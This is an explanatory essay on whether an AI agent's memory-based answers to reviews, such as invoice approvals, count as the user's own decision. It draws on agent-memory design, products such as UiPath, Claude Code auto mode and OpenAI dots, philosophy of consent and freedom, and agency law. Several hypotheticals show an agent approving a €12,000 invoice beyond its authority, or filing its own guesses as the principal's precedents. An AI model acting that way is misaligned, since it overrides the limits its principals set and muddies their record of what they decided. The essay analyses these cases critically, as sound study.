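# Whether an AI agent's answer from memory can stand in for a person's own judgement on a review

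## What it means for an agent to answer a review from memory

AI agents are programs, usually built on a large language model, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending email, editing files, booking travel and paying bills. Many keep records of the people they work for and draw on them later. This memory lets an agent answer requests addressed to its user. For example, when an accounts system sends a manager a payment to approve, or a colleague sends a draft for comments, the agent can reply before the manager has seen the payment or the draft.

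In this report, a *review* is any request that a person look at something and approve it, reject it or comment on it. The *principal* is the person asked for their judgement. The *delegate* is whoever answers in the principal's place, which can be a deputy or spouse but here is usually an AI agent. An *answer from memory* is a reply that the delegate builds from stored records of the principal, without asking the principal about the item under review.

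Ana, a fictional employee with an ordinary job, reviews supplier invoices for a mid-sized company. She gets 1,000 a year, approves 970 and rejects 30. For each one she looks at who is billing, for what and how much, then clicks a button. She sometimes types a reason, mostly when she rejects. Her agent has all her past answers on file. An invoice arrives while Ana is on a plane, and the agent approves it. What her colleagues may conclude from that approval depends a good deal on how the agent reached it.

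### How an agent's memory works

A language model by itself carries nothing over from one session to the next. Its parameters normally stay fixed after training, and beyond them it has only its context window, the text it can process at one time. Designers therefore add a memory store outside the model. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the resulting system as a loop of writing to the store, managing it and reading from it.

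Writing a record to memory is the simple part. Ana rejects an invoice from the printers on 3 March with the comment "no delivery note", and the system saves that. Du calls such a record of a particular event *episodic*. Managing the stored records is less straightforward, because the system may merge, summarise or delete them, or distil several into a general statement, which Du calls *semantic* memory. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on three separate days, and the store ends up with "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". Du considers this step fragile and hard to validate. Three rejected print invoices could likewise become "Ana requires a delivery note from the printers", a sentence Ana never wrote. It may well be true, but it is a hypothesis about Ana that, once stored, looks exactly like an instruction from her.

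The system then reads from the store, which is usually too large to give the model in full for every new item, so it selects a few records. The common method turns each record into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system does the same to the new invoice and fetches the few records whose numbers are closest. Du points out that the most similar records may not be the most useful. For a new caterer's invoice, the record that matters might be Ana's rejection of a different supplier with the same bank account, and a search based on the wording of the two invoices would not connect them. Ana's rejections are also rare. Five records drawn at random from her file would all be approvals about 86 percent of the time (0.97 to the fifth power). A good search should do better than a random draw, but it has few rejections to find.

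The definition in *From Storage to Experience* (2026), another survey, makes the last step precise:

*m* = Retrieve(*M*, *o*)

*a* ~ π(*a* | *I*, *o*, *m*)

Here *M* is the whole store, *o* the new item, *m* the records that the search returns, and *I* the fixed instructions the model runs under. The model, π, uses *o*, *m* and *I* to assign probabilities to possible replies, and the system picks the reply *a* at random according to those probabilities, so the same invoice can in principle get different replies on different runs.

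Ana's 1,000 answers are stored in *M*, but the model works only from *m*. Although the agent has her past answers on file, nearly all of them play no direct part in its reply on any given invoice. The model also has to relate the records in *m* to the item in *o*, and it does so with its parameters, which come from training on text by an enormous number of other people. If Ana has never had an invoice for drone hire, the reply will rest on, say, two approvals for camera hire and whatever training has made likely about drone hire in general. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the reply reflects Ana's own judgement.

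Du notes that an agent's actions shape what goes into the store, and the store shapes later actions, so one bad record can affect many later steps. If the agent approves the drone invoice and the system files this as one more approval, then when the next drone invoice arrives, the agent will find a precedent that Ana never set. A careful design would record who gave each answer.

Consumer products also mix these sources. OpenAI originally gave ChatGPT a list of saved notes about the user, and in April 2025 it added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that curates memories from the chat history. The sources listed in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* include past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions. The user writes custom instructions to direct the system but does not write the memories that the background process assembles from old chats.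 Both can feed into one reply.

### Repeating, applying a rule, predicting

At least three different activities pass for an answer from memory, and each needs its own justification.

The agent may simply repeat a decision the person has already made. Suppose Ana approved an invoice on Tuesday, the payment system crashed, and on Thursday it requested approval again. The agent can justifiably reply "approved" if the record is genuine, the invoice is the same, Ana hasn't changed her mind, and the second request is for the same thing as the first. The last condition fails if the supplier sent the invoice twice and the second copy triggered Thursday's request. Ana approved only one payment, so repeating her approval would pay the supplier twice. Checking these conditions is clerical and doesn't require predicting anything about Ana.

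The agent may instead apply a *standing instruction*, a rule that the principal has laid down in advance for a class of cases. Suppose Ana has written, "Approve the monthly electricity bill if it is under €600." The agent is justified in approving this month's bill because Ana made the rule and had the power to make it, the rule is still in force, and the bill falls under it. Ana need not have any opinion about this particular bill. A bill for €590 that includes a €200 late fee also meets the rule's wording, but once the agent tries to work out what Ana would want done about the fee, it is guessing at her views rather than applying her rule. The line about delivery notes from the printers isn't a standing instruction either, however often it turns out right, because Ana never laid it down. She could make it one by reading and confirming it.

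When Ana has decided neither the item nor the class it belongs to, as with the drone invoice, the agent can only predict her answer. Justifying such an answer requires evidence that the agent's predictions match Ana's own answers on similar items. A file of her past answers doesn't supply that evidence until someone tests predictions against answers she gave independently. Even a pollster who could forecast Ana's vote perfectly couldn't cast it for her, so the justification also requires a reason to count a prediction as an answer at all.

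In the company's log all three may appear as the same word, "approved".

### What some current products do

UiPath, which sells office automation software, offers a tool for building agents that can *escalate* a case, meaning they stop and ask a person to decide. According to *Agent memory*, UiPath's documentation for a feature still in preview, the system stores the inputs, the person's comment and the outcome of each resolved escalation. The next time the agent is about to raise the same escalation, it searches for similar past cases. If the best match clears a similarity threshold, the agent applies the stored outcome and continues "without human intervention". Otherwise, the case goes to a person, whose resolution becomes a new memory.

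UiPath describes this as reusing human decisions, but whether the agent is repeating a decision or predicting a new one depends on the settings. UiPath's *Configuring agent memory* explains that whoever builds the agent gives each input field a weight, with the weights adding up to 100 percent. It recommends high weights for fields that define the case and low ones for fields that vary freely. Suppose Ana's company gives the supplier's name 60 percent, the type of goods 30 and the amount 10. In spring Ana approved a €900 invoice from a supplier, which now bills €9,000 for the same type of goods. Say the first two fields match perfectly and the amounts score 0.2. If the overall score is a plain weighted average, it comes to 0.92, and with a threshold of 0.9 the invoice goes through without Ana seeing it. With weights of 40, 20 and 40, the score drops to 0.68 and the invoice goes to Ana. The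 system is predicting Ana's answer from one similar case, and the person who decided which differences would matter to her, by choosing the weights, may be someone else who never asked her.

The answer the system reuses may not even be Ana's. Several agents can share one memory space, and UiPath's list of what is stored does not include the name of the person who resolved the case. This is probably fine for a company that only wants consistent handling, but it matters if anyone later reads the outcome as Ana's judgement. UiPath's *Escalations and Agent Memory* described an earlier version of the feature in December 2025. That version let the person resolving a case exclude it from memory, and it discarded memories after three months, so the record of one annual insurance invoice would have been gone before the next arrived. Both versions have the advantage of sending unfamiliar cases to a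 human by default. Declining to answer and referring the item to the principal is called *abstention*, and not every delegate does it.

UiPath's other memory type retrieves a set number of similar past cases before the run and places them in the model's context as examples. The model then produces its own answer. This is the retrieve-and-generate scheme from the formulas above.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can answer on a developer's behalf without answering from memory. By default, it asks the developer to approve every file change and command. In auto mode, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains, Claude makes these permission decisions "on your behalf". Before each action runs, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) checks it for signs of danger, such as mass deletion of files or leaking of sensitive data. Safe actions proceed and risky ones are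 blocked, and if Claude keeps attempting blocked actions, the developer eventually gets a prompt. Because the classifier checks for danger, it has no reason to catch a harmless command that the developer might reject for doing the job in an ugly way. The developer authorises this arrangement by switching auto mode on, but passing the check doesn't show that the developer would have approved the action.

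OpenAI's Dots, always-on personal agents launched in September 2026, combine nearly all the approaches described so far. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which are standing instructions that users can set for their preferences. According to the Japanese version of the launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), a dot will learn the user's preferences and way of thinking over time, which it could use for prediction. For some actions, the dot asks for the user's approval. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television drops $300 in price after the user has bought it. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

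In use, it can be hard to separate recalling a fact from predicting what a person wants. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer tried out a dot, which answered a bookkeeper's questions and declined a radio show's request that conflicted with Newton's schedule. The conflict was on the calendar, but people do move appointments for a radio show they want to be on. Unless Newton had told the dot to decline anything that clashed, its refusal included a small prediction about how much Newton wanted to be on this show.

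### Authority, match and correctness

When an agent has answered for someone, we can ask whether the agent was authorised to give that answer, whether the principal would have given the same one, and whether it is right. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two are met. People treat them as one because all three are usually met.

Ana's company requires her to review any invoice above €10,000 personally. The agent approves a €12,000 bill for roof repairs. The roofers did the work at the agreed price, and Ana would have approved the bill. The company loses nothing, but it still doesn't have the required sign-off, because the agent has no authority to give it, however accurate its judgement.

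An agent's answer can be correct without matching the one the person would have given. Suppose Ana has handed all invoices below €10,000 to an agent. A translator bills €400 for a rush job that Ana's colleague ordered by phone, and the company owes the money. Ana doesn't know about the call and would have rejected the invoice because it has no order number. The agent approves it because the records it retrieved for this translator were all approvals. This outcome is better than the one Ana would have produced, but it isn't evidence of what Ana thinks about invoices without order numbers.

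An agent's answer can match the person's own and still be incorrect. Suppose a fraudster copies the cleaning company's usual invoice but changes the bank account. The agent has authority to approve the invoice and does so. Ana would have approved it too, because she never compares account numbers, so showing her the invoice afterwards and asking her to confirm the approval wouldn't catch the fraud.

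Authority, match and correctness also need different evidence. The evidence for authority is the instructions Ana and her employer gave. Checking for a match requires Ana's own answer, given without seeing the agent's. Agreement must still be counted carefully, because an agent that approved everything would agree with her most of the time. Correctness is checked against delivery notes, contracts and account numbers, and Ana's opinion is only one more piece of evidence.

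The difference between matching the person's answer and being correct is larger for some kinds of review than for others. Whether an invoice is owed doesn't depend on what Ana thinks. The right answer to the radio invitation is largely whatever Newton would want on reflection, so misjudging Newton's wishes is nearly the same as getting the answer wrong. Comments are harder than either, because two people can word the same objection differently, so someone has to decide what counts as the same answer before anyone can check for a match.

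It isn't always clear which of the two a product is supposed to deliver. One heading in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* reads "Dots are an extension of you", which sounds like a promise to match the user's own answers. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that, at the launch, OpenAI's chief executive compared delegating to a dot with delegating to an engineer or a chief of staff. People often hire an engineer because the engineer will make better technical decisions than they would. An employer who wants that from a delegate has little reason to complain when its answers differ from their own, or to treat those answers as a record of their own judgement.

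## Philosophical arguments on when a delegated answer is the person's own decision

Suppose Ana writes a birthday message to a friend on 1 March and schedules it for the 14th. Her phone sends it that morning while she is asleep. Most people would say Ana sent the message, since she chose the friend, the words and the date, and the phone only had to send it on time. But the friend's father died on the 13th. Ana did decide to send a cheerful message on the 14th, but if she had been awake that morning, she would have decided not to. Even when the only software involved is a timer, it is hard to say whether the message was what Ana decided.

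People who build automation often promise that the human still decides. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur, who builds software in government, thinks the world is more complicated than this promise assumes. The post compares two reminders of a friend's birthday. One is a calendar entry, and the other comes from an AI agent, which adds that the user should wish her well. The friend is happy with a message prompted by the calendar but appalled by one prompted by the agent. Yet anyone could set their calendar to add "You should message her" to every birthday, and then the two reminders would do the same job.

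A promise that a human will make the final decision doesn't help much on its own, because earlier steps determine what that decision is about. In benjosaur's example, a government asks the public about a policy, and somebody has to sort the many responses into themes before anyone chooses what to do. Different themes would make different policies look reasonable, so software that picks the themes takes over part of the choice. Similarly, an agent that puts "routine, same as last month" above an invoice has done some of the approving before Ana clicks. benjosaur worries less about steps that call for no judgement, such as forwarding a certain report to a certain address. But the timer on Ana's message is such a step, and it still took away her chance to check the message one last time before it was sent.

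"Ana decided" can mean that she gave someone the power to answer, that the result is what she would have chosen, that the answer came from her own mind, or that she considered the matter herself. Philosophers have defended ideas close to each, and these ideas lead to different conclusions about her invoices.

### Authorisation

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), calls a person who speaks for someone else an actor, and calls the person who gave the authority, and who owns the words, the author. An agreement that the actor makes within that authority binds the author as if the author had made it. In the case of the translator whose €400 invoice had no order number, the argument goes like this:

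1. If a person authorises a delegate to answer for her, the answers that the delegate gives within that authority are hers.
2. Ana authorised her agent to answer for invoices below €10,000.
3. The agent approved the translator's invoice within that authority.
4. So the approval is Ana's.

This argument doesn't depend on what Ana would have said. The approval is hers even though she would have rejected the invoice. If she could disown any answer she wouldn't have given, the translator couldn't rely on an approval until she had confirmed it, and delegating the job would be of little use. A manager who tells a deputy "you decide while I'm away" accepts in advance that she won't like all of the decisions.

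An agent's answer can count as a person's own decision only if that person actually appointed the agent to answer for them. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) describes consent as the exercise of a normative power, an ability to change what other people may or must do. Such a power has its normal effect only when somebody exercises it. Appointing a delegate seems to be a power of the same sort. Suppose the IT department switched on the agent's memory and nobody asked Ana whether it could answer for her. Even if the company had authorised the agent to approve payments and the payments were in order, Ana would not have approved them.

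It can also be unclear what Ana authorised, since she may have told the agent to "answer the way I would". Hobbes says that an agreement doesn't bind the author if the actor goes against or beyond the authority given, so perhaps the translator's approval isn't hers. But if every mismatch with Ana's own view took the agent outside its authority, nobody could tell whether an approval was valid without finding out what she would have said, which the appointment was meant to make unnecessary. It seems more sensible to read "answer the way I would" as an instruction on how to use the authority. A mismatch is then a bad answer that is still Ana's, just as an employee's bad purchase is still the employer's. Law has its own rules for such cases, including rules for approving afterwards what a delegate did without permission, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

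A more serious objection is that authorisation makes the approval Ana's only in roughly the way a debt is hers, in that she has to answer for it. It doesn't mean she decided anything about the translator. She made one decision, to appoint the agent, which then dealt with several hundred invoices. benjosaur makes the same distinction in a footnote, arguing that requiring a human to make the decision is more demanding than requiring a human to be accountable, since otherwise someone could meet the requirement just by offering to take the blame.

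### Effective freedom

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, has argued that a person can be free in some matter without making the choice herself. The argument came out of a debate over his "liberal paradox" of 1970. Sen had proved that no rule for turning individual preferences into a consistent social ranking can work for every pattern of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and leave at least two people decisive over matters in their own personal sphere. Critics asked what it takes to be decisive. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) distinguishes a narrow answer, that a person is decisive only if she makes the choice, from a broad one, that it is enough if what she *would* have chosen determines the outcome.

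Sen favours the broad answer. One of his examples is an unconscious patient who would have refused a certain treatment. The doctors withhold it, although they think that this lowers the patient's chances of recovery, and Sen holds that they serve the patient's liberty by doing so. Police who prevent muggings also serve the liberty of people who don't want to be mugged, even though the police are the ones exercising control. Sen called this indirect liberty and, in later work, effective freedom. For Ana, the argument would be:

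1. A person is free in a matter if her preference determines the outcome.
2. Her preference can determine the outcome while someone else does the choosing.
3. The agent approves and rejects invoices according to Ana's preferences.
4. So Ana keeps her freedom over her invoices while she is on the plane.

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher who defends Sen's view, argues that a person determines an outcome only if they get it because they want it. If the agent approved everything, Ana would get her way on 970 invoices out of 1,000 but would have determined none of them, because the agent would have approved them whatever she wanted. Pettit requires that the outcome follow the person's preference, whatever that preference is. Without this condition, people could free themselves by adjusting their wishes, and a prisoner who came to like prison would be there freely. An agent that meets the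 condition is *tracking* Ana's preferences, meaning that its answer would change if hers did.

Pettit adds a condition that Sen doesn't state, that freedom must not depend on someone else's favour. An oil-rich ruler might, on a whim, spend a fortune on his poor subjects, giving them food, excellent teachers and treatment abroad when they are seriously ill. They are free to turn any of it down. Pettit denies that they have the freedom Sen is after, because the ruler can stop whenever he likes, however likely he is to continue. If freedom could depend on favour, Pettit argues, people could become free by learning to flatter. *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* gives the domestic example of a wife who can make her own choices only because she happens to have a husband who allows it.

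Ana could be in a similar position. Her agent may follow her preferences closely today only because an administrator has left the similarity weights alone and the vendor hasn't replaced the model. If either can change that without asking or telling her, she has a say over the invoices only as long as they allow it. This dependence is a matter of degree, as Pettit grants, and it can be reduced. Delegates can take guidance from a person's past instructions, or guess at her preferences under threat of dismissal if they guess badly. She may also go along with an arrangement because it gives her what she wants, ready to change it if it stops doing so. Pettit calls this last relation *virtual* control, and in a later chapter, *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen*, he again separates it from active control. Ana has virtual control only if she would find out that the agent's answers had drifted from hers,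 so being able to switch the agent off isn't enough if she never looks at the log.

Some philosophers do not accept that indirect liberty is liberty. Sugden's *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* argues that Sen's defence of the idea fails. Sugden, Robert Nozick and others had objected earlier that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty. In their view, liberty is about who gets to choose, and a person whom nobody consulted did not get to choose. G. A. Cohen complained that Sen often sees freedom where people have merely had their preferences satisfied by luck, and Pettit doesn't try to defend Sen against that charge.

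Even if Sen is right, his argument doesn't show that Ana approved the drone invoice. A pedestrian whom the police keep safe hasn't policed the street, and Sen doesn't claim that the unconscious patient made a decision. Ana's freedom could likewise be intact without her having approved the invoice. Her freedom is probably not at stake anyway, because Sen was concerned with what he called a person's "recognised personal sphere". Whether Casey Newton appears on a radio show falls within that sphere, so an agent that declines invitations as Newton would have done may well be serving Newton's liberty. But whether the printers get paid is the company's business. The company values Ana's preferences about invoices because she is good at spotting bad ones, and it doesn't owe her any particular outcome.

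### Hypothetical consent and substituted judgment

John Rawls argued that the principles of a just society are those that people would agree to if they didn't know what place they would have in it. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, replied in *The Original Position* (1975) that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. In one of his examples, a man who doesn't know what his painting is worth would have sold it for $100 on Monday if anyone had offered. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

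1. An agreement binds a person because she made it.
2. A person who would have agreed if asked has not made an agreement.
3. So the fact that she would have agreed doesn't bind her.

Suppose an agent answers for Ana from old records. On Monday she would have approved a caterer's invoice for €2,000. On Tuesday a colleague tells her that half the food never arrived. If the agent approves the invoice on Wednesday because everything in its memory supports approval, it has given the answer Ana would have given on Monday, and she is right to say that she never agreed to pay.

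Enoch raises another difficulty, that hypothetical consent may add nothing to the reasons behind it. An unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion would consent because she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about, but those already look like reasons enough to give her the blood. The difficulty is worse for invoices. Ana would approve the printers' bill because the leaflets arrived and the price was the agreed one, and these facts are also why the company should pay. Her predicted approval could still be *evidence* that the bill is in order. Enoch gives the example of asking what Jesus would do, which may be a good way to find out what is right even if the fact that he would do it isn't what makes it right. On this reading the agent is a substitute for a competent checker, and the company should replace the agent as soon as it finds a better checker, even one that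 agrees with Ana less often.

Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent can matter in its own right, and he gets there by asking why actual consent matters.

1. Actual consent matters partly because it lets people live by commitments that they regard as their own, and partly because some matters are theirs to settle.
2. Treating someone as she would have agreed to be treated can keep faith with her commitments.
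3. It can't leave the matter to her, because she hasn't settled anything.
4. So what she would have agreed to can be a reason to treat her that way, but it is not a decision of hers.

Enoch calls the two concerns *nonalienation* and *sovereignty*. To show that they differ, he imagines that his daughter, concerned for his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner even when he insists. Her refusal threatens none of his deep commitments, but whether to salt his own food is up to him. She couldn't justify refusing by saying that he would have decided differently under other conditions.

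Enoch's argument for nonalienation compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One has a fear of needles that he would like to be rid of. The other is a Christian Scientist, and her refusal is part of how she understands herself. Enoch judges that doctors may give blood to the first patient, and that giving it to the second is at the very least more troubling. The predicted answer is the same in both cases, so Enoch explains the difference by whether the patient endorses their own refusal. Hypothetical consent also matters on this account. A doctor who withholds blood from the Christian Scientist does so because the commitment is her own, not because of the doctrine, which the doctor may think is false. A Jehovah's Witness's refusal would count in the same way.

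These cases bear on *substituted judgment*, the standard that tells a surrogate to decide as the person would have decided. How accurately surrogates predict that decision is an empirical matter, but for Enoch's anxious patient even a perfectly accurate prediction would be the wrong thing to follow. Ana may have something like that patient's fear of needles. Suppose a courier was rude to her two years ago, and she has queried and rejected its invoices on thin grounds ever since. She is a little ashamed of this, and if asked whether she wanted a deputy to carry on the grudge, she would say no. But her file contains almost nothing about which of her answers she stands behind, so an agent working from it will reproduce the grudge and match her answers very well.

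A person may also want to be asked even when an agent can correctly predict their answer. Enoch borrows an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Similarly, Ana would approve all of a colleague's late expense claims, but would still mind finding out that he no longer had to ask her.

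An agent that follows a choice Ana has made respects that choice, though following it can take some interpretation. Enoch mentions a composer who seems to have made a slip in her score. Someone who corrects it may be carrying out her decision, but not if she is there insisting that it isn't a slip. Similarly, if Ana's rule for the electricity bill said "under €60" and every bill for years had been around €500, an agent that read this as €600 could claim to be carrying out her decision, until she said that she meant 60. Where Ana has made no choice, as with drone hire, there is none to respect. An agent that correctly predicts her answer satisfies a preference but doesn't exercise her right to decide. If she stands behind that preference, the agent also treats her as a person with commitments, which is worth something.

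Enoch's patients are unconscious, so nobody can ask them, and sovereignty is mostly not at issue in their cases. Ana will be reachable when she lands at four o'clock. Unless the bill is urgent or she has told the agent to go ahead, the usual excuse for substituted judgment doesn't apply, and the agent can abstain and leave the invoice for her.

### The extended mind

An agent's memory might be closer to Ana than a deputy, who is a separate person. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that some of a person's beliefs can be outside her head. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, decides to go, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, does the same but recalls the address instead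 of looking it up. She clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to deny that Otto believed it before he opened his notebook.

1. What makes information someone's belief is the part it plays in guiding her, wherever it is.
2. Otto's notebook plays the part for him that Inga's memory plays for her.
3. So the information in the notebook is among Otto's beliefs.

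This argument applies to Ana only if her agent's memory guides her as the notebook guides Otto. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case so clear. He rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting the notebook, he can easily get the information from it, and he automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether belief requires past endorsement, but they regard the other three features as crucial.

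The agent's memory mostly fails the criteria on this list. The agent consults it all the time, but Ana just looks at the invoice and clicks. Depending on the product, she may have no easy way to read it. She can't automatically endorse a record that the agent retrieves without her knowledge while she is on a plane. Only some of the records meet the condition of past endorsement. The record of her rejecting the printers' invoice on 3 March meets it, and so does a standing instruction that she wrote herself. "Ana requires a delivery note from the printers", which the system distilled from several rejections, doesn't meet it until she reads it and agrees.

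Suppose instead that Ana has a very poor memory for suppliers, so she opens the file before every decision and relies on what she finds there. The file may well then be part of her memory in Clark and Chalmers's sense, but she is now doing the review herself. Otto, too, decides to go to the museum before he opens his notebook, which only supplies the address.

An inference from the memory has a weaker claim to be Ana's than the memory itself. Even if every record were a belief of Ana's, none of them is about drone hire, so the model has to work out an answer. A defender could reply that this reasoning is Ana's too, because Clark and Chalmers believe that reasoning can also extend beyond the head. They cite research on Tetris, whose players rotate falling shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they fit. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including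 the time to select the button, and about 1,000 in the head. But the Tetris player presses the button, sees the result and acts on it, whereas the agent's conclusion goes to the accounts system without passing through Ana. A second run might also give the opposite answer, and it would be strange if Ana's view depended on which run the company happened to get.

Clark and Chalmers extend their argument from notebooks to other people. Given enough trust, reliance and accessibility, a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about their favourite meals, and a secretary or accountant might hold some of an employer's beliefs. An AI agent that has worked for someone for years could plausibly do the same. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers this claim about particular beliefs the more contentious half of their argument, and it has an awkward consequence in Ana's case. Clark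 and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and they conclude that he believes the museum is on 51st Street. If the agent's memory is likewise part of Ana's mind, a false record about her is her own mistaken belief rather than an error about her. Comparing the agent's answers with Ana's would then mean comparing her with part of herself, so asking whether the agent answers as she would makes sense only if the agent is separate from her.

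### Judgement that the reviewer has to exercise

Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes Eleanor, who has begun to wonder about eating meat. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she doesn't understand why. She couldn't explain it in her own words or work out what to think about a similar case. Hills argues that we need this kind of understanding to justify ourselves to other people and to act for the right reasons, and that we don't normally get it just by taking someone's word.

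Hills writes about people who receive moral verdicts, whereas the agent gives verdicts to others in Ana's name. Much of the argument still applies to the agent, and it extends beyond morality.

1. Some reviews ask the reviewer to understand an item and to be able to answer for her view of it.
2. She doesn't come to understand the item because a delegate has answered for her, even if the answer is the one she would have given.
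3. So a matching answer doesn't supply what these reviews ask for.

A company may require Ana to personally review any invoice above €10,000. If the rule's only purpose is to catch bad bills, a sufficiently good checker could do the job, and the company might reasonably change the rule. But the company may also want someone who can explain to the auditor in June why it spent €12,000 on a roof. If an agent approved that bill without Ana seeing it, she can't explain it, even if she would have made the same decision. Requests for comments often have a second purpose too. A colleague who sends Ana a draft plan wants her remarks, and also wants her to have read it before Thursday's meeting.

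Sen (1987) argues in *Freedom of Choice* that doing something and choosing to do it aren't in general equivalent. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the one who could have eaten is fasting. His notation reflects this distinction by writing *x*/*S* for choosing *x* from a set of options *S*. When Ana looks at an invoice and approves it, she has chosen "approve" from a set that also contained "reject", but when the agent approves it during her flight, nobody has given her any options.

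Sen's notation also matters for prediction, because people's choices can depend on options that they don't take. Sen might choose *The Times* when all the newspapers are available, but no newspaper at all if the government permitted only *The Times*. Suppose the company's old invoice form had a "query" button and the new one doesn't. When Ana approved invoices on the old form, she chose approving over both querying and rejecting, so her past approvals are weaker evidence than they seem of what she would do with only the two remaining buttons.

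Probably few of Ana's 1,000 invoices call for exercised judgement, though the number is open to dispute. Nobody will ask her to account for the electricity bill, and the company just wants to pay the right amount. A more uncomfortable objection is that Ana's own approvals may fail the test. If she clears forty invoices in the five minutes before lunch, she won't be able to explain them in June either. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) begins from the observation that consent is extremely important and also often suspicious, and we should regard a hurried click the same way. Someone who defends exercised judgement should probably accept this objection. The requirement is that somebody think about the item, so a company that invokes it against agents has to apply it to its staff as well.

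### Where the positions conflict and where they agree

Authorisation and effective freedom lead to different conclusions about the translator's invoice. Ana had authorised the agent, so the approval is hers, but the outcome went against her preference. The two also conflict over the €12,000 roof, where the agent produced the outcome she would have preferred but had no authority to do so.

Sen and Enoch could well give the doctors of an unconscious patient the same advice, but they would describe it differently. Sen would say that doctors who follow the patient's wishes serve her liberty, while Enoch would say that they honour her commitments but that she doesn't exercise her right to decide. The difference matters in practice once the person can be asked, because on Enoch's account an agent that doesn't ask her takes something from her that even a perfectly accurate answer can't replace.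 Sen's view is closer to this than it may seem, since the 1987 lecture allows that choosing may be valuable in itself.

The sharpest conflict is between authorisation and a person's own judgement. Ana can authorise the agent to approve a roof if the company lets her, but the agent can't understand the roof for her. Whether a review requires her authorisation or her own judgement depends on its purpose, and whoever asked for the review usually decides that, not Ana.

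These disagreements hardly matter when an agent only repeats a decision. If it resends Ana's Tuesday approval after the payment system's crash, and nothing relevant has changed, all five positions can treat the answer as her decision, because she made a choice, got what she preferred, endorsed what is on file, and used her own judgement. The agent needs only the authority to pass the approval on. This does not apply if the second request asks for a fresh review.

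The positions also nearly agree on standing instructions, because Ana used her own power and judgement when she made the rule. They differ in marginal cases. Ana's rule covers the electricity bill with the late fee, for example, but she might have preferred to dispute the fee. And if a review requires her to look at this particular bill, a rule she wrote last year doesn't meet that requirement.

These views disagree about predictions. If Ana authorised the agent to answer by prediction, she is accountable for its approval of the drone invoice, even if the prediction is wrong. Sen and Pettit could say that the approval serves her freedom, if invoices fall within her personal sphere at all and if the agent follows her preferences reliably and not at someone else's pleasure. Enoch would count the prediction as a reason to act when nobody can reach her. The prediction doesn't meet Clark and Chalmers's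 conditions, and if the review required Ana to understand the invoice, the prediction doesn't give her that understanding. Accuracy alone doesn't make the approval Ana's own decision on any of these views.

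## How law and institutions decide whose decision it was

Suppose the drone company sends its invoice a week before the filming, and Ana's agent approves it while she is on the plane. The drone company then turns down another job for the day of the filming. When Ana lands, she says she would have rejected the price. The drone company's owner cares more about whether the company will be paid than about whether the approval expressed Ana's autonomy.

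Since long before software existed, courts have dealt with disputes like this using agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, set out the American version in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The Restatement isn't legislation, but American courts often follow it.

### Authority, and approval after the fact

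In agency law, the principal is whoever the agent acts for. For Ana's invoices, the principal is her employer, which has to pay them, and Ana is its agent. She can pass the job to a deputy only as far as her employer allows. Suppose it allows this, and she picks a colleague called Ben.

Ben has *actual authority* to approve an invoice if he reasonably believes, based on what the people he acts for have said or done, that he is supposed to approve it. If Ana told him to approve whatever the events team orders, and the team ordered a drone, his approval is valid even if Ana would have objected to the price. If she told him last week that the company never pays for drones, he has no actual authority to approve it. The principal's wishes matter more under this rule than under most, but only if somebody communicated them, and only as a reasonable deputy would have understood them.

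*Apparent authority* exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. Suppose the company has told its suppliers that Ben's approval is final, but Ana has privately told him to refuse drones. If he approves one anyway, the company has to pay, because the supplier couldn't see Ana's instruction and the company could have avoided the misunderstanding. Ben's own assurance that he has authority wouldn't be enough.

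Ratification covers acts that nobody authorised. If the company accepts what Ben did, his approval has the same legal effect as if he had been authorised from the start. The company can ratify by saying so, or by conduct that only makes sense if it consents. It can't keep the parts of the deal it likes and drop the rest. It isn't bound if it ratified without knowing the material facts and didn't realise it was missing them.

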